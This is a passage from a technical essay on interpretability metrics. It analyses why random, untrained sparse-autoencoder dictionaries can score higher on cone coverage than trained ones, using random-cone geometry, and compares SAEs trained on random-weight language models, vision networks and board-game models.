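Suppose the narrow pair came from training on photographs of birds, with one atom for red feathers and one for orange feathers, while the three spread-out atoms were chosen without any data. If the reference list has a single entry, "curved beak", at 90 degrees, the trained pair scores 0.03 and the arbitrary trio scores 1. The pair's low score is fair because it has no atom for beaks, but the trio scores 1 without having one either.

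Adding atoms raises coverage only if they widen the cone. In the plane, a wedge of $w$ degrees (up to 180) has an average coverage of $1/4 + w/360$ over all directions. The 20-degree wedge therefore has a coverage of 0.31, and adding a hundred more atoms inside it would not change that.

The three atoms 120 degrees apart were chosen to be spread out. Three atoms drawn at random fall within one half of the plane in three cases out of four, and then they cannot rebuild some directions. This becomes less likely with more random atoms.

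### When the cone fills the whole space

In any number of dimensions, the atoms can rebuild every concept direction unless they all lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. If they do, no sum of them can cross it, and the direction pointing straight away from the atoms has a coverage of 0. If there is no such hyperplane, the cone is the whole space and coverage is 1 for every concept direction, because a convex cone smaller than the whole space always fits inside a half-space.

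Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, found the exact probability of the first case. For $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions,

$$P(\text{all in one half-space}) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Hug and Schneider (2021) state the conditions, which are mild, in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones*. The atoms must be independent draws from one distribution that makes $\mathbf{x}$ and $-\mathbf{x}$ equally likely and puts no probability on any single hyperplane through the origin. Atoms satisfy this if their entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero or uniformly from an interval centered at zero.

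The proof counts sign patterns. Since each atom is as likely as its opposite, we can draw $N$ lines through the origin first, then toss a coin for each to decide which way its atom points. This gives $2^N$ equally likely sign patterns. A pattern puts all the atoms in one half-space if some vector $\mathbf{u}$ has a positive inner product with every atom. As $\mathbf{u}$ moves, the pattern that meets this condition changes only when $\mathbf{u}$ crosses one of the $N$ hyperplanes perpendicular to the lines, so there are as many such patterns as there are regions between the hyperplanes. In the plane, there are $2N$ regions, so the probability that all the atoms lie in one half-space is $2N/2^N$, or 3/4 for three atoms. In $d$ dimensions, the number of regions is twice the sum in Wendel's formula.

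The formula also gives the probability of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ fair coin tosses. When $N = 2d$, there are $2d-1$ tosses, so getting at most $d-1$ heads means getting more tails than heads. The probability is therefore exactly one half in any number of dimensions.

In high dimensions, the chance that the cone fills the space rises abruptly as the number of random atoms passes $2d$. With 1,000 dimensions, that chance is about one in a million for 1,800 atoms and one half for 2,000. For 2,200 atoms, the chance of failure is only about one in 100,000. Hug and Schneider show that if the ratio $N/d$ stays fixed above 2, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows.

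SAEs are usually at least this large. The chess SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues had 8 or 16 atoms per dimension, and random dictionaries of that size would almost certainly fill the space. Rocchi and colleagues used a default expansion factor of 2 in their experiments, at which the probability of filling the space is one half.

### How much a smaller cone covers

A random cone that misses part of the space can still contain most of a typical direction. To say how much, we need the average of cone coverage over all directions, and geometers already have a name for it. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, define the statistical dimension $\delta(C)$ of a cone $C$, a number that extends the ordinary idea of dimension from subspaces to cones. One of several equivalent formulas for it is

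$$\frac{\delta(C)}{d} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\Pi_C(\boldsymbol{\theta})\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\Pi_C(\boldsymbol{\theta})$ is the nearest point to it in the cone. Without a penalty, the nearest point is what the best recipe rebuilds, so the right-hand side is the average coverage of a random direction.

For a subspace of $k$ dimensions, the statistical dimension is $k$ and the average coverage is $k/d$. For $d$ atoms at right angles to each other, the statistical dimension is $d/2$. This is because a random direction has a component along each atom, and on average half of these components are negative. Non-negative weights can rebuild the positive components completely but cannot rebuild the negative ones, so on average half of the squared length is lost.

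Random atoms aren't exactly at right angles, but the same coin-tossing governs them. Godland, Kabluchko and Thäle (2020), in *Random Cones in High Dimensions I*, give the distribution of the number of atoms in the best recipe for a random direction, averaged over random cones. It is the number of heads $B$ in $N$ fair tosses, capped at $d$. A recipe of $k$ atoms rebuilds $k/d$ of the squared length on average, so

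$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\min(B, d)\big]}{d} \approx \min\!\left(\frac{N}{2d},\, 1\right).$$

Each additional atom therefore adds about $1/(2d)$ to the average until there are $2d$ atoms. The approximation is worst at $N = 2d$, where the cap removes some of the heads. Godland and colleagues give the shortfall in statistical dimension at that point as about $\sqrt{d}/(2\sqrt{\pi})$. Dividing by $d$ gives a coverage loss of 0.009 for 1,000 dimensions.

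| Random atoms in 1,000 dimensions | Chance that all lie in one half-space | Average coverage without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ($N=d$) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 ($N=2d$) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 4,000 ($N=4d$) | below $10^{-200}$ | 1.00 |

At $N=2d$, the cone has a 50% chance of filling the whole space, but average coverage is already 0.99, so the random cones that don't fill the space must miss very little of it.

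The result in the first row depends on the rule that weights can't be negative. If they could be, 1,000 independent atoms would span all 1,000 dimensions and coverage would be 1. The rule halves the score at $N = d$, but adding another 1,000 random atoms recovers almost all of the loss.

These recipes use many atoms. For $N = 2d$ in 1,000 dimensions, the best recipe for one concept direction combines nearly 1,000 atoms, or nearly half of the dictionary. This would not normally count as finding the concept, and Rocchi and colleagues expect a genuine match to need only a few atoms. But coverage is computed from the length of the rebuilt vector, so a recipe with 1,000 atoms can score as high as a recipe with one, unless there is a penalty or cap on the number of atoms per concept.

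A larger dictionary does not always have a larger cone. CRAFT, an older method that Rocchi and colleagues include in their framework, finds atoms whose entries are all non-negative. Such atoms stay in the part of the space where every coordinate is at least zero, and that region has a statistical dimension of $d/2$. A CRAFT dictionary therefore has an average coverage of at most 0.5 over random directions, even with a million atoms, while 2,000 random atoms in 1,000 dimensions reach 0.99. (Its coverage of a particular list of concepts can of course be higher than 0.5 if their directions also have mostly non-negative entries.)

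### What the L1 penalty changes

Rocchi and colleagues include the L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of weight, so the best weights don't fully reconstruct the concept direction. In the simplest case, one atom of length 1 points exactly along a concept direction of length 1. The best weight is then $1 - \lambda/2$ rather than 1, and coverage is $(1-\lambda/2)^2$. For $\lambda = 0.2$ that is 0.81, even though the dictionary contains the exact concept direction.

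The penalty lowers coverage more for indirect recipes, because they need more total weight. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the three atoms at 120 degrees give a coverage of 0.81 for a concept lying on one of them, but 0.64 for a concept halfway between two, which needs weight on both. The two atoms 20 degrees apart give a coverage of 0.81 for a concept in the middle of their wedge. So with the penalty, a narrow dictionary can have higher coverage than a spread-out one if the narrow one points at the concept. For the concept at right angles to the wedge, the penalty reduces coverage from 0.03 to 0.005.

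Random atoms in high dimensions are a more extreme case of the indirect recipe. The inner product between a random atom and a fixed direction, both of length 1, is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. The minimisation uses an atom only if its inner product with the part not yet rebuilt reaches $\lambda/2$. At the start, only about 6% of random atoms reach this threshold when $\lambda = 0.1$, but nearly all those with a positive inner product reach it when $\lambda = 0.001$.

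The next table gives the expected coverage of a unit-length concept direction by random unit-length atoms, again in 1,000 dimensions. The rows with a penalty come from the standard large-dimension approximation for L1-penalised least squares.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 1,000 atoms | 2,000 atoms | 4,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
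| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The same random dictionary of 2,000 atoms can thus score 0.99 or 0.03, depending on a setting unrelated to the concepts. With a penalty, coverage also keeps rising beyond $2d$ atoms. The cone can't get any larger by then, but with more atoms, some happen to lie closer to the concept, so the recipe needs less total weight.

The score also depends on the length of the concept direction. Doubling that length quadruples its squared length but only doubles the total weight in its recipe, which is equivalent to halving $\lambda$. Doubling the length of every atom also halves the effective penalty, because each atom then needs only half the weight. A concept direction of length 10 tested at $\lambda = 0.1$ therefore gets the same score as one of length 1 tested at $\lambda = 0.01$. With 2,000 random atoms, that score is 0.60, compared with 0.03 for a direction of length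 1 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The length of a CBM's concept direction is a by-product of how the classifier was trained, so the same dictionary can get quite different scores on two CBMs whose directions differ only in length.

Coverage equals one minus the share of squared length left over only when $\lambda = 0$, because otherwise the penalty is subtracted too. In the one-atom example with $\lambda = 0.2$, the leftover share is 0.01, so one minus the leftover is 0.99, but coverage is 0.81. The difference of 0.18 is the penalty, 0.2 times a weight of 0.9. For 2,000 random atoms at $\lambda = 0.01$, one minus the leftover is 0.82 and coverage is 0.60. Someone who reports one minus the leftover as coverage will get a higher number from the same recipes.

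### Any direction will do

The averages so far are over random concept directions, but real concept directions aren't random. This makes no difference if the dictionary is random and isotropic, meaning that rotating it leaves its probability distribution unchanged. A dictionary of independent normal entries with equal variance is exactly isotropic, and remains so after each atom is scaled to length 1.

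To see why, take two concept directions of the same length: $\mathbf{v}$, which a CBM learned for "curved beak", and $\mathbf{w}$, which came out of a random number generator. Some rotation $R$ turns $\mathbf{v}$ into $\mathbf{w}$. If we rotate the dictionary along with the concept, every distance stays the same, so the best recipe keeps its weights and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{v};\, D) = \mathrm{Cov}(R\mathbf{v};\, RD) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{w};\, RD).$$

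The rotated dictionary $RD$ is as likely to be drawn as $D$, so the expected coverage of the beak direction equals that of the meaningless one. The argument doesn't assume that the penalty is absent, so it holds for every value of $\lambda$.

The same holds for a whole list of concepts, because coverage adds up the rebuilt squared lengths and divides by a total that doesn't depend on the dictionary. For a random dictionary, the expected score depends only on the number of atoms and their lengths, the number of dimensions, $\lambda$ and the lengths of the concept directions, not on what the concepts are or whether the network learned them. If $\lambda = 0$, it doesn't depend on the lengths either.

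The coverage of individual directions also stays close to the average. With 1,000 random atoms in 1,000 dimensions and no penalty, the coverage of a single fixed direction has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. A researcher therefore couldn't learn anything about two concepts from scores of 0.51 and 0.48.

Measurements by Rocchi and colleagues fit this well. They trained SAEs on three vision models and two image collections, then computed how well random dictionaries of the same size cover the atoms of the trained ones. For the two models with 768 dimensions, all four scores lie between 0.623 and 0.626. For the third model, which has 2,048 dimensions, the scores are 0.515 and 0.508. The scores therefore vary with the number of dimensions but hardly at all with the images. The approximation behind the table above gives 0.63 and 0.51 if there are twice as many atoms as dimensions,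 all lengths are 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.01, so a single penalty weight can account for all six scores.

Conversely, the trained dictionaries cover the random atoms with scores from 0.10 to 0.45. These scores do vary with the model and the images, as expected of dictionaries learned from data.

Rocchi and colleagues give a similar but less direct explanation for the high coverage of random dictionaries. They prove that if the trained cone lies inside the random cone, the random dictionary can rebuild everything the trained one can. As evidence that it does lie inside, they cite the asymmetric scores (0.51 to 0.63 one way, 0.10 to 0.45 the other). But a coverage of 0.51 doesn't establish containment, and with a penalty the score couldn't reach 1 even if containment were perfect. Wendel's theorem is a better justification. The random cone is the whole space half the time at $N = 2d$, and almost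 always for larger dictionaries. When it is the whole space, it contains every cone, including the trained one.

The reported median distance between pairs of atoms measures how spread out they are. It is 1.4142 for the random dictionary, which is $\sqrt{2}$, the distance between two directions of length 1 at right angles. For the trained dictionaries it is 1.3900 on the bird photographs and 1.4051 on ImageNet. Even differences this small can matter in high dimensions, where a small component shared by all the atoms is enough to shrink their cone. If the trained atoms also have length 1, a distance of 1.39 corresponds to a cosine of 0.034. Suppose this comes from a component of 0.18 that all the atoms share along one direction. In 2,048 dimensions, the random part of an atom along that direction has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.18 is about eight standard deviations, and practically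 every atom ends up in the same half-space.

The median distance can't confirm that this happened, because sets of directions with the same median distance can have cones of very different sizes. For example, the $d$ coordinate directions are all $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and their cone covers half of a random direction on average. Adding their $d$ opposites keeps the median distance at $\sqrt{2}$ but expands the cone to the whole space.

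## The experiment in which an untrained dictionary scored higher than a trained one

The geometry of random cones implies that a dictionary can get high cone coverage without any training. Rocchi and colleagues compared trained and untrained dictionaries as a sanity check on their metrics, and the trained ones had lower coverage in every setting they tried.

### The setup

The experiment used three image networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network whose final pooled layer gives 2,048 numbers per image. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and DINOv2 is a transformer that learned from images without labels. Both transformers give vectors of 768 numbers. Pairing each network with each of the two image collections, CUB (168 concepts) and ImageNet (3,545 concepts), gives six settings.

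In each setting they froze the network and trained a CBM and a TopK SAE on the same layer. The CBM's concept directions served as the reference. The SAE had twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions and kept about 0.5% of them active, which is 20 of 4,096 for ResNet-50 and 8 of 1,536 for the transformers. They compared it with an SAE of the same architecture that still had its random initial weights. Both SAEs had the same number of latents, so dictionary size can't explain a difference in their scores.

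### The scores

The first version of the paper gives the scores below. Each cell shows the trained SAE first and the untrained one second.

| Setting | Coverage | R² | Top-k F1 | Alignment of directions | Alignment of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.241 / 0.662 | 0.968 / 0.864 | 0.224 / 0.235 | 0.099 / 0.063 | 0.062 / 0.052 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.193 / 0.869 | 0.881 / 0.729 | 0.052 / 0.074 | 0.156 / 0.068 | 0.086 / 0.052 |
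| ViT-B/16, CUB | 0.261 / 0.666 | 0.736 / 0.638 | 0.170 / 0.168 | 0.208 / 0.103 | 0.066 / 0.075 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.012 / 0.908 | 0.491 / 0.173 | 0.061 / 0.053 | 0.116 / 0.070 | 0.145 / 0.047 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.275 / 0.736 | 0.847 / 0.795 | 0.170 / 0.166 | 0.331 / 0.102 | 0.076 / 0.096 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.028 / 0.745 | 0.409 / 0.268 | 0.060 / 0.068 | 0.114 / 0.078 | 0.119 / 0.048 |

The untrained dictionary's coverage is higher in all six settings, by a factor of 2.5 to 75. A later version of the paper, which averages over three random seeds, reports 0.25 for the trained dictionary and 0.65 for the untrained one with ResNet-50 on CUB, and 0.013 and 0.914 with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Some trained scores changed a lot between versions (for DINOv2 on CUB, from 0.275 to 0.143), but the untrained dictionary still scores higher in all six settings.

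So a cone coverage of 0.25, or even 0.65, is not by itself evidence that an SAE found the concepts. The experiment tested only TopK SAEs at one size and one density. Some denser or larger trained SAEs in the same paper score above 0.65, although a larger random dictionary would score higher too.

The untrained scores also vary, from 0.66 to 0.91, although a random dictionary's expected score doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. The two ViT-B/16 settings presumably differ in only one factor that does affect it, the lengths of the concept directions. If so, the large-dimension approximation from the previous section implies that the ImageNet concept directions are roughly eight times as long as the CUB ones. The 0.91 would therefore reflect how large the classifier's weights grew.

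The trained dictionary's score also depends on the reference. Rocchi and colleagues trained CBMs for CUB on ResNet-50 in different ways. A TopK SAE scored 0.118 against one that learned the concepts before the bird species, and 0.178 against one that learned both together.

### What the other columns measure

R² measures how well all the latents together predict the CBM's concept scores. Rocchi and colleagues fit a linear regression from the latents to those scores and compute

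$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \|\mathbf{c}_n - \hat{\mathbf{c}}_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|\mathbf{c}_n - \bar{\mathbf{c}}\|^2},$$

where $\mathbf{c}_n$ holds the CBM's scores for image $n$, $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_n$ the regression's predictions and $\bar{\mathbf{c}}$ the average scores. The trained SAE wins in all six settings, but on CUB the untrained one is not far behind.

The CUB values are probably too high for both dictionaries. CUB has only 11,788 images, 5,994 of them in the standard training split, and the regression has 4,096 predictors. In the later version, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents get an R² of 1.0000 on CUB with ResNet-50, with no variation between seeds, as happens when a regression has more predictors than images and is scored on the images it was fitted to. ImageNet has far more images, so its R² values are more trustworthy, and the gap for ViT-B/16 is wide there (0.491 against 0.173).

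Top-k F1 compares the two models one image at a time. Each latent is first matched to the concept whose CBM score correlates with it most strongly across images. For each image, the metric is then the F1 between the concepts matched to the $k$ most active latents and the $k$ concepts with the highest CBM scores.

In the first version, the untrained SAE has the higher top-k F1 in three of the six settings. In the later version, the trained SAE scores higher, with 0.092 against 0.060 for ResNet-50 on CUB. Both scores are much lower than the 0.224 and 0.235 in the first version, so the calculation probably changed between versions.

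For that setting, the first version reports the entropy of the translations, which is a clue to how an untrained SAE could do so well. Entropy is high when the latents spread evenly over many concepts. (The printed values exceed 1, which the printed formula doesn't allow, so they must be plain entropies in bits.) The trained SAE has an entropy of 6.89 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 119 concepts, while the untrained SAE has 4.86 bits, equivalent to about 29. If those 29 are common concepts that often appear on the CBM's list, translating nearly everything into them would give a respectable F1.

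The last two columns start from the SAE and look for the best concept, whereas coverage starts from the concept. With $m$ latents, they are

$$\rho_{\text{geom}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \max_i \big|\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{d}_j, \mathbf{v}_i)\big|, \qquad \rho_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \max_i \big|\mathrm{corr}(z_j, c_i)\big| .$$

The first measure correlates the entries of an atom $\mathbf{d}_j$ with those of a concept direction $\mathbf{v}_i$. The second correlates a latent's activity $z_j$ with a CBM score $c_i$ across images. Trained atoms align better with the concept directions in all six settings, but the untrained SAE's activity aligns better with the CBM scores in two of them, the two transformers on CUB.

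The later version uses a single alignment score. Rocchi and colleagues interpret a rise in it as atoms moving closer to the concept directions and latents becoming active on more similar images. The trained SAE scores higher throughout, though the difference is negligible for ViT-B/16 on CUB (0.0922 versus 0.0919).

The trained SAEs predict the concept scores better than the untrained ones and have better-aligned atoms, so a failed training run can't explain their low coverage.

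The reversal may be specific to the cone formula. Benson and colleagues found that a trained dictionary scored higher than an untrained one on the satellite data, where coverage is a count of map classes. Their BatchTopK SAE covered 140 classes at the lower threshold and 116 at the higher one. An untrained random dictionary with the same number of atoms and the same sparsity covered 120 and 88, and an SAE with random, frozen atoms but a trained encoder covered 129 and 110. The comparison with Rocchi and colleagues is loose because the networks and concepts are different. But the result agrees with those from the board games and bird photographs, where trained SAEs also got higher activity-based scores than untrained ones.

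### Coverage during training

Rocchi and colleagues also trained one TopK SAE for 75 epochs on CUB with ResNet-50 and computed the metrics every five epochs. The training loss fell gradually, while R², top-k F1 and the alignment score improved overall.

In this setting, coverage falls from about 0.65 for the untrained dictionary at epoch 0 to about 0.25 for the fully trained one. Anyone who used coverage to choose between the first and last checkpoints would therefore keep the untrained dictionary.

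### Whether a larger cone explains the result

Rocchi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the random dictionary's larger cone. Their proof requires that cone to contain the trained one, but the scores they cite don't establish this, as the previous section explained. The individual scores still show how much of the space each trained cone reaches.

The first two numeric columns below give those scores, averaged over three seeds. Each score uses the atoms of one dictionary as the reference directions for the other. The last column gives the trained dictionary's coverage of the CBM's concept directions from the later version.

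| Setting | Random dictionary covering trained atoms | Trained dictionary covering random atoms | Trained dictionary covering concept directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.515 | 0.096 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.508 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| ViT-B/16, CUB | 0.625 | 0.262 | 0.201 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.624 | 0.450 | 0.013 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.626 | 0.113 | 0.143 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.623 | 0.267 | 0.010 |

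The last two columns show that cone size can't be the whole explanation. If a trained dictionary scored low only because its cone was small, it should cover concept directions about as well as random ones. The ImageNet dictionary for ViT-B/16 covers 0.450 of random directions and 0.013 of the concepts. The penalty can't account for this, because it has less effect on long directions, and the untrained score of 0.914 implies that these concept directions are long. DINOv2 shows the same pattern on ImageNet, with 0.267 for random directions and 0.010 for concepts. So in these two settings the trained cone misses the region where the concept directions lie, even though it isn't especially small.

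In every network, the ImageNet dictionary also covers more of the random directions than the CUB dictionary does, but less of its own concepts.

Rocchi and colleagues' other evidence is that the median distance between atoms is larger in the random dictionary, by less than 2%. They used this distance as a stand-in for the size of each dictionary's convex hull because they found that calculating that size in so many dimensions would take too much computation.

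The convex hull is the wrong object to measure in any case, because its size does not give the size of the cone. The hull of a set of atoms contains only their weighted averages, with weights that add up to 1, while the cone contains sums with any non-negative weights. Doubling the length of every atom therefore doubles the width of the hull but leaves the cone unchanged.

A large random cone does explain why the untrained dictionary scores high. Why the trained dictionary scores so low on ImageNet remains open.

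### Where the concept directions point

One possible reason is that atoms and concept directions serve different purposes, though this is an inference from the published figures that Rocchi and colleagues did not test. An SAE uses its atoms to reconstruct activations, so training should move the atoms towards where activations lie. A CBM's concept direction consists of classifier weights that have to score images with the concept above images without it, which requires negative weights on whatever the images without it have more of.

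Suppose that images of birds with curved beaks have activations near $(3, 2)$ and all other images have activations near $(4, 1)$. An SAE with one atom along each direction, and one active latent per image, separates the two groups perfectly. A classifier can separate them with the direction $(-1, 1)$, whose inner product with the activations is about $-1$ for the curved beaks and $-3$ for the rest. Adding a constant offset of 2 turns these into scores of about $1$ and $-1$. But both atoms have a negative inner product with $(-1, 1)$, so the best recipe uses neither, and coverage is 0 even though the SAE has found the concept.

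ResNet-50 resembles this example because its last block sets negative values to zero before the pooling step averages them, so the pooled features are never negative. If the atoms had no negative entries either, their coverage of concept directions with weights spread evenly around zero would be limited to about 0.5, like that of CRAFT's atoms. The limit isn't strict, because the SAE's constant offset allows atoms to have some negative entries. Still, the trained scores of 0.17 to 0.25 are well below it, and the untrained scores are above it.

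There is some direct evidence that trained atoms crowd together. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 atoms on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million ImageNet images. Compared with random vectors, more of the atoms pointed in similar directions, and the dictionary was concentrated in fewer dimensions. Fel and colleagues suggest that the SAE may place more atoms where the activations vary most because this reduces reconstruction error.

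However, their SAE requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, which causes some of the crowding, and the TopK SAEs in the sanity check have no such requirement. Their SAE also had a few pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts, and these pairs make the cone wider.

The lowest scores for trained SAEs come from the two transformers on ImageNet. Their activations can be negative, so the argument about signs in ResNet-50 doesn't apply to them. The untrained SAE's scores for alignment of directions suggest a different explanation. A random atom's best correlation with 168 independent directions should average about 0.105 in 768 dimensions and 0.065 in 2,048. The reported CUB values are 0.103, 0.102 and 0.063, which match this chance calculation closely. With 3,545 independent directions in 768 dimensions,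 the average should be about 0.14, but the reported ImageNet values are 0.070 and 0.078, which only ten or twenty independent directions would produce. The ImageNet concept directions must therefore also be close together.

The concept directions may be clustered on the opposite side from the atoms. Most of the 3,545 concepts are absent from most images, so the classifier's output should nearly always be negative. Its offsets can help make the output negative, but so can weights that point away from the average activation. If the atoms lean towards the average activation, nearly all of them would have a negative inner product with nearly every concept direction.

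The coverage of 0.013 fits this guess. When a single atom has a positive cosine with a direction, it can rebuild a share of the direction's squared length equal to the square of that cosine, provided the penalty is negligible, as it should be for directions this long. The best atom for a typical ImageNet concept can therefore have a cosine of at most about 0.11, while the best of 1,536 random atoms would reach about 0.12 by chance. The trained atoms still have better directional alignment in this setting, 0.116 against 0.070. The two results are compatible because the alignment formula takes absolute values, so it counts an atom that points against a concept as aligned with it, while cone coverage can't use that atom.

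Flipping the sign of every concept direction and recomputing coverage could test, with little compute, whether the directions point away from the activations. If they do, the trained dictionary's score for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet should rise far above 0.013. The random dictionary's expected score would not change, because each of its atoms is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions.

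## What an untrained network already contains

Rocchi and colleagues tested a random dictionary on a trained network. The reverse test trains an SAE in the normal way, but on the activations of a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so if its SAE covers a reference concept, the match must come from the inputs, the architecture or the scoring rule. The SAE's coverage score is the floor for that list of concepts, and a trained network's score is evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds this floor. The floor can be anywhere from almost zero to almost the trained network's score.

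### Why random weights don't erase the input

An untrained network's weights are random but fixed, so the same input always gives the same activation. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called its embedding. In an untrained model, the embedding of "papers" points in an arbitrary direction, but that direction is the same wherever the word occurs. The input is also about as sparse as it can be, because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands.

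Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ preserves this sparsity. If an activation is a sum of concept directions $\mathbf{f}_j$ with strengths $a_j$, then

$$W\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j\,(W\mathbf{f}_j).$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions but not how strongly each one is active, so a direction that was active on 1% of inputs is still active on the same 1%. Directions at right angles also stay nearly at right angles. If $W$ has independent normal entries and 512 rows, the cosine between them afterwards is typically about 0.04. An SAE that could separate the old directions can therefore usually separate the new ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for activations with a little noise added.

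Transformers also preserve the input through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The current token's embedding is therefore still part of the activation many layers later.

Image researchers noticed something similar long before SAEs. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) credits Jarrett and colleagues with discovering that features from an untrained one-layer convolutional network could do about as well on vision tasks as fully trained networks.

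### Whether random networks preserve sparse structure or create it

The algebra above covers a single matrix, but networks also have nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues consider two hypotheses about what these steps do. One is that the inputs already have sparse structure and random networks largely preserve it. The other is that random networks amplify this structure, or even introduce it into inputs that have none. They built toy models to test whether each hypothesis is plausible.

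In the simplest example, each of 10,000 points is a mix of three strengths in two dimensions. The strengths come from a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives mostly small values and a few very large ones, so one strength usually dominates and the points form arms along three directions. The points then pass through an untrained two-layer network with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The arms are still visible in the output, and fewer points lie between them. This suggests that the network somewhat amplifies the structure as well as preserving it, though this is only one example in two dimensions.

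The larger toy model had 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. An SAE trained directly on these inputs recovered the true directions almost perfectly, as long as its sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. The true directions in the random network's output are unknown, so Heap and colleagues instead measured how sparse the SAE's code could be while explaining a given share of the variance. They compared the result with that for Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread.

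The SAE could encode the structured data much more sparsely than the noise before they passed through the random network, but only slightly more sparsely afterwards. The network's output was fairly sparse for both inputs, which favours the second hypothesis. This may be because the output of such a network is itself a sum of fixed vectors with non-negative weights, roughly half of which are zero, and an SAE fits sums of this form.

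Heap and colleagues also tested real word vectors, including GloVe, a standard pretrained set. These differed less from noise than the toy data did, and passing either the word vectors or the noise through a random network again allowed sparser codes. However, this test counts each word once, while running text repeats common words often enough that an SAE can give them their own latents. The test therefore probably understates how much sparse structure is in a language model's input.

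They find some evidence for both hypotheses and leave open which matters more. For coverage, though, only preservation can produce real matches. Sparse structure that a network creates from noise may improve an SAE's reconstruction, but it is unrelated to the labels on a reference list.

### Language models with random weights

The main experiment of Heap and colleagues, first posted in January 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026, used Pythia, a family of language models that comes with its initial weights as well as its final ones. They took models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each:

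- the trained model
- the model at step 0, before any training
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn from a Gaussian that has the mean and variance of the trained matrix
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word gets a different vector every time

The SAEs had an expansion factor of 64 and kept 32 latents active on each token. A large language model read the texts that most strongly activated a latent and wrote an explanation of it, without using a list of reference concepts. In a test called fuzzing, the model then saw texts with some tokens highlighted and used only the explanation to predict whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the AUROC of its predictions, averaged over 100 latents per SAE.

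For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on reconstruction measures. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier result noted by Heap and colleagues, that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues could tell trained from random one-layer transformers by this kind of score in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

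Heap and colleagues speculate that scores rise with model size because larger SAEs have more specific latents. Their checks give this little support. On the 160M model, expansion factors from 16 to 128 made little difference. On the 1B model, an SAE with an expansion factor of only 2 and four active latents had much worse reconstruction but similar explanation scores.

The control rules out the explanation that the overlap arises because the language model gives every SAE a high score. It gives high scores only when latents respond consistently to something in the text, and a randomised model provides such latents because its embeddings are consistent. In one randomised version of the 6.9B model, a latent was active on the token "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Another was active on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Andersen". If "religion" were on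 a reference list, the second latent would get partial credit for it, although the network had no information about religion beyond the spelling of a word.

To measure how far latents depend on single tokens, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated each latent most and computed the share $p(v)$ of its total activation that fell on each token $v$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

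A latent's entropy is zero if it is active on only one token, and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, so the randomised models' late-layer latents were about as tied to particular tokens as their early-layer latents.

Entropy is more informative when combined with a measure of how well latents can be explained. The control had consistently high entropy, but its latents were nearly impossible to explain, so high entropy by itself isn't evidence of learning. In the randomised versions of the 6.9B model, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well. Averaging explanation scores over latents hides this difference, because single-token latents are easy to explain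 and can keep the average high.

Heap and colleagues point out that a random network does perform a kind of computation, and that its SAE may describe that computation correctly. It would be a mistake to credit that result to training. They don't argue, however, that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones.

### Board games

The gap between trained and random networks is much larger for chess and Othello. The table lists the best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained for pieces on squares. The board reconstruction score pools all latents with a precision of at least 0.95.

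| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

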